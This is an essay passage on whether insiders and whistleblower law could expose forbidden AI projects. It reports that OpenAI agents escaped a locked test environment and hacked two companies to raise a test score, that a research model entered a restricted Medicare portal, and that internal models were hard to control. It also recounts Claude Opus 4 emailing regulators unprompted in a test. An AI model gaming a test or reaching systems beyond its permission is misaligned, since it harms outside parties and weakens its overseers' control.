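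OpenAI's staff have shown how much power they have when they act together. After the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. But they used this power to keep an executive when many of them were about to sell shares in the company, and they are not known to have used it to stop a project.

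On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

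Signing the letter took little courage, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work, in a statement thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter also asks only for the means to slow down later, and does not commit anyone to refuse an assignment or report a colleague.

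Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that his resignation was reportedly the main motive for a safety bill that senators from both parties were negotiating.

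Concern inside the companies seems to go well beyond those who resign. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

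These warnings show that AI researchers will criticise their employers. Policing a ban would be harder, since they would have to refuse to work on a particular project or reveal one that their employer wanted to hide.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. That June, it published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

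Google removed both promises in February 2025. Two of its senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The promises had lasted less than seven years, and the employees who won them had no legal way to make Google keep them. Their refusal had not stopped Maven either, because Palantir and other contractors carried on the work.

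A later letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", addressed the problem of replacement contractors. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. But a government needs only one willing supplier, and both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories were also a small share of the two workforces, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people.

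### Where AI differs from medicine

A doctor who takes part in forbidden work can lose her licence to practise. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so no professional body can bar an engineer from the field. An engineer who loses one job can look for another at a rival or start a company.

Journals and public funders also have less influence. AI companies earn money from products and keep the methods behind their best models secret, so a journal's refusal to publish their work would do them little harm. Private investors pay for most of the largest training runs.

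Confidentiality agreements also restrict individual employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

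The sums are now larger. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as future billionaires or people soon to be worth tens of millions. Suppose an engineer owns $10 million in shares and expects that exposing a forbidden project would cut their value by a fifth. Speaking out would cost her $2 million before any legal fees. But an engineer who has already sold her shares can afford to resign.

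Doctors broadly agree that cloning a person is wrong, but AI researchers disagree about what is too dangerous to build. Some of Mills's sources thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. A fixed limit on training compute would help, because an engineer who knew how many chips a run used, and for how long, could recognise a breach without having to decide whether the model was dangerous.

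### Legal protection for people who report

The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who report dangers from AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

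A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger. They would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October the Senate's version of that bill was still a committee text (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the amendment was not yet law.

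An AI ban could narrow this gap if Congress wrote it into national law, because an employee who reported a breach would be reporting an illegal act. Such a law would do less for someone inside a classified government project. Edward Snowden, who revealed secret surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, still faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia.

The European Union has stronger rules. A 2019 directive forbids retaliation against workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. If an employer dismisses or otherwise harms a worker who has made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. That rule matters because the real reason for a dismissal is often hard to establish. In January 2026,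 for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The EU's rules have limited reach, however, because most leading developers do their research elsewhere and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

China has no comparable law for AI workers. In 2019 its State Council called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations to regulators. This does not protect people who go to a journalist or a foreign government, and broad laws on state secrets and espionage make doing so dangerous. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist, for privately warning colleagues about the illness that became known as Covid-19. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly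 told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soviet germ weapons scientists also faced travel restrictions.

A ban that relied on insiders would therefore expose breaches in America and Europe more readily than in China. American officials could reasonably object that such a deal would restrict American companies more than Chinese ones. Rotblat wanted every party to pass the same law protecting informants, but a government that planned to cheat could pass the law and still punish them.

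### What insiders have exposed, and how long companies waited

No insider has yet publicly exposed a secret training run. The closest case came in 2024, when Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this but later confirmed it. The tests had begun in late 2022, about a year and a half before the public learned of them.

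The same newspaper reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. OpenAI's executives told their staff that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers. Hundreds of employees could have known about the breach, but it stayed secret for about 15 months.

OpenAI has since disclosed some incidents itself, though not always quickly. On 18 June 2026, one of its research models entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said its review had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. The breach became public about two weeks after OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister,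 Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that part of the delay was in Canberra.

When OpenAI announced the hacks of the two companies on 21 July, the Medicare breach was 33 days old. Australia did not learn of the breach for another 51 days. OpenAI may not have known about it either for part of those 84 days. Even that would be worrying for a ban on dangerous training, because a company cannot report violations its staff have not noticed.

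Reporting laws could shorten these delays. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach because it defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such requirements spare employees a hard choice by making the company responsible for reporting, but they work only if the company obeys.

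### How likely a secret project is to leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of how long groups can keep secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come to light long ago. If N people know a secret and each has a chance r of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within t years is

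1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − r)^N])

Grimes estimated r from three exposed scandals, on the assumption that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the NSA's surveillance he counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 and six years of secrecy. This gives

r = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / 6)^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.0000041

or about four in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as much.

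AI companies may leak at a far higher rate than that. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 10,000 employees and 25 of them, roughly the number of Mills's sources, talked to reporters in a year, the rate would be 2,500 in a million. This is only an illustration, because some of her sources may work elsewhere and expressing worry anonymously is much safer than exposing a state secret.

| Leaks per million people per year | 30,000 people for 16 years | 200 people for two years |
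|---|---|---|
| 4.09 (NSA) | 84% | 0.16% |
| 245 (FBI) | Almost 100% | 9% |
| 2,500 (illustration from AI companies) | Almost 100% | 55% |

The first column of results roughly fits the Soviet germ weapons programme, if half of its 60,000 or so workers knew enough to expose it. The programme stayed hidden for about 16 years after it expanded in the early 1970s. Even at the lowest leak rate, it had only a 16 percent chance of staying hidden that long. One case proves little, but people probably leak less often when they cannot leave the country and the state controls their jobs and homes.

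A secret AI project could be much smaller. With 200 people working for two years, the chance of a leak ranges from about one in 600 to more than one in two, depending on how often each person is assumed to leak. Nobody knows the true rate, but a government running a forbidden project would try to staff it with people it expected not to talk to reporters.

Grimes admits several weaknesses in the model. It uses only secrets that came out, which may make people look more likely to leak than they are. But it also counts everyone employed by an agency, including those who knew nothing, which has the opposite effect. If only 1,000 people at the NSA had known about the surveillance, the same calculation would give a rate of 123 in a million instead of four. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) revises the equation for groups whose size changes but leaves the results for constant groups unchanged.

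Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that three scandals this different cannot support a general rate. Health officials had openly described the Tuskegee study in medical journals, for instance, while Snowden had to plan his leak carefully. Hagen also points out that a leak often fails to convince anyone. A government accused of running a forbidden AI project could deny it, and an engineer without documents would have trouble proving otherwise.

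The model also assumes that people decide independently, but one resignation can encourage others, and one prosecution can scare a whole laboratory into silence. A leak may also come too late, since a project that needs two years of secrecy will already have succeeded if someone exposes it in the third.

### Fewer witnesses

The more research AI systems can do, the fewer people need to know about a project. For example, an agent that monitors a training run could replace an engineer who would have noticed that the run had exceeded a limit. Mills's sources said that the companies' unreleased models had advanced rapidly in AI research, among other fields.

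If automation let 20 people do the work of 200, the chance of a leak over two years would fall from 55 to about 9 percent at the highest rate in the table, and from 9 to 1 percent at the FBI's rate. The 20 would probably also be senior people with the most money at stake, or officials chosen for their loyalty.

AI agents might sometimes report wrongdoing themselves. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4 model found evidence of fraud in a fictional drug trial and tried to email American regulators about it. A company or government running a forbidden project could train its models not to do this, or cut off their access to email.
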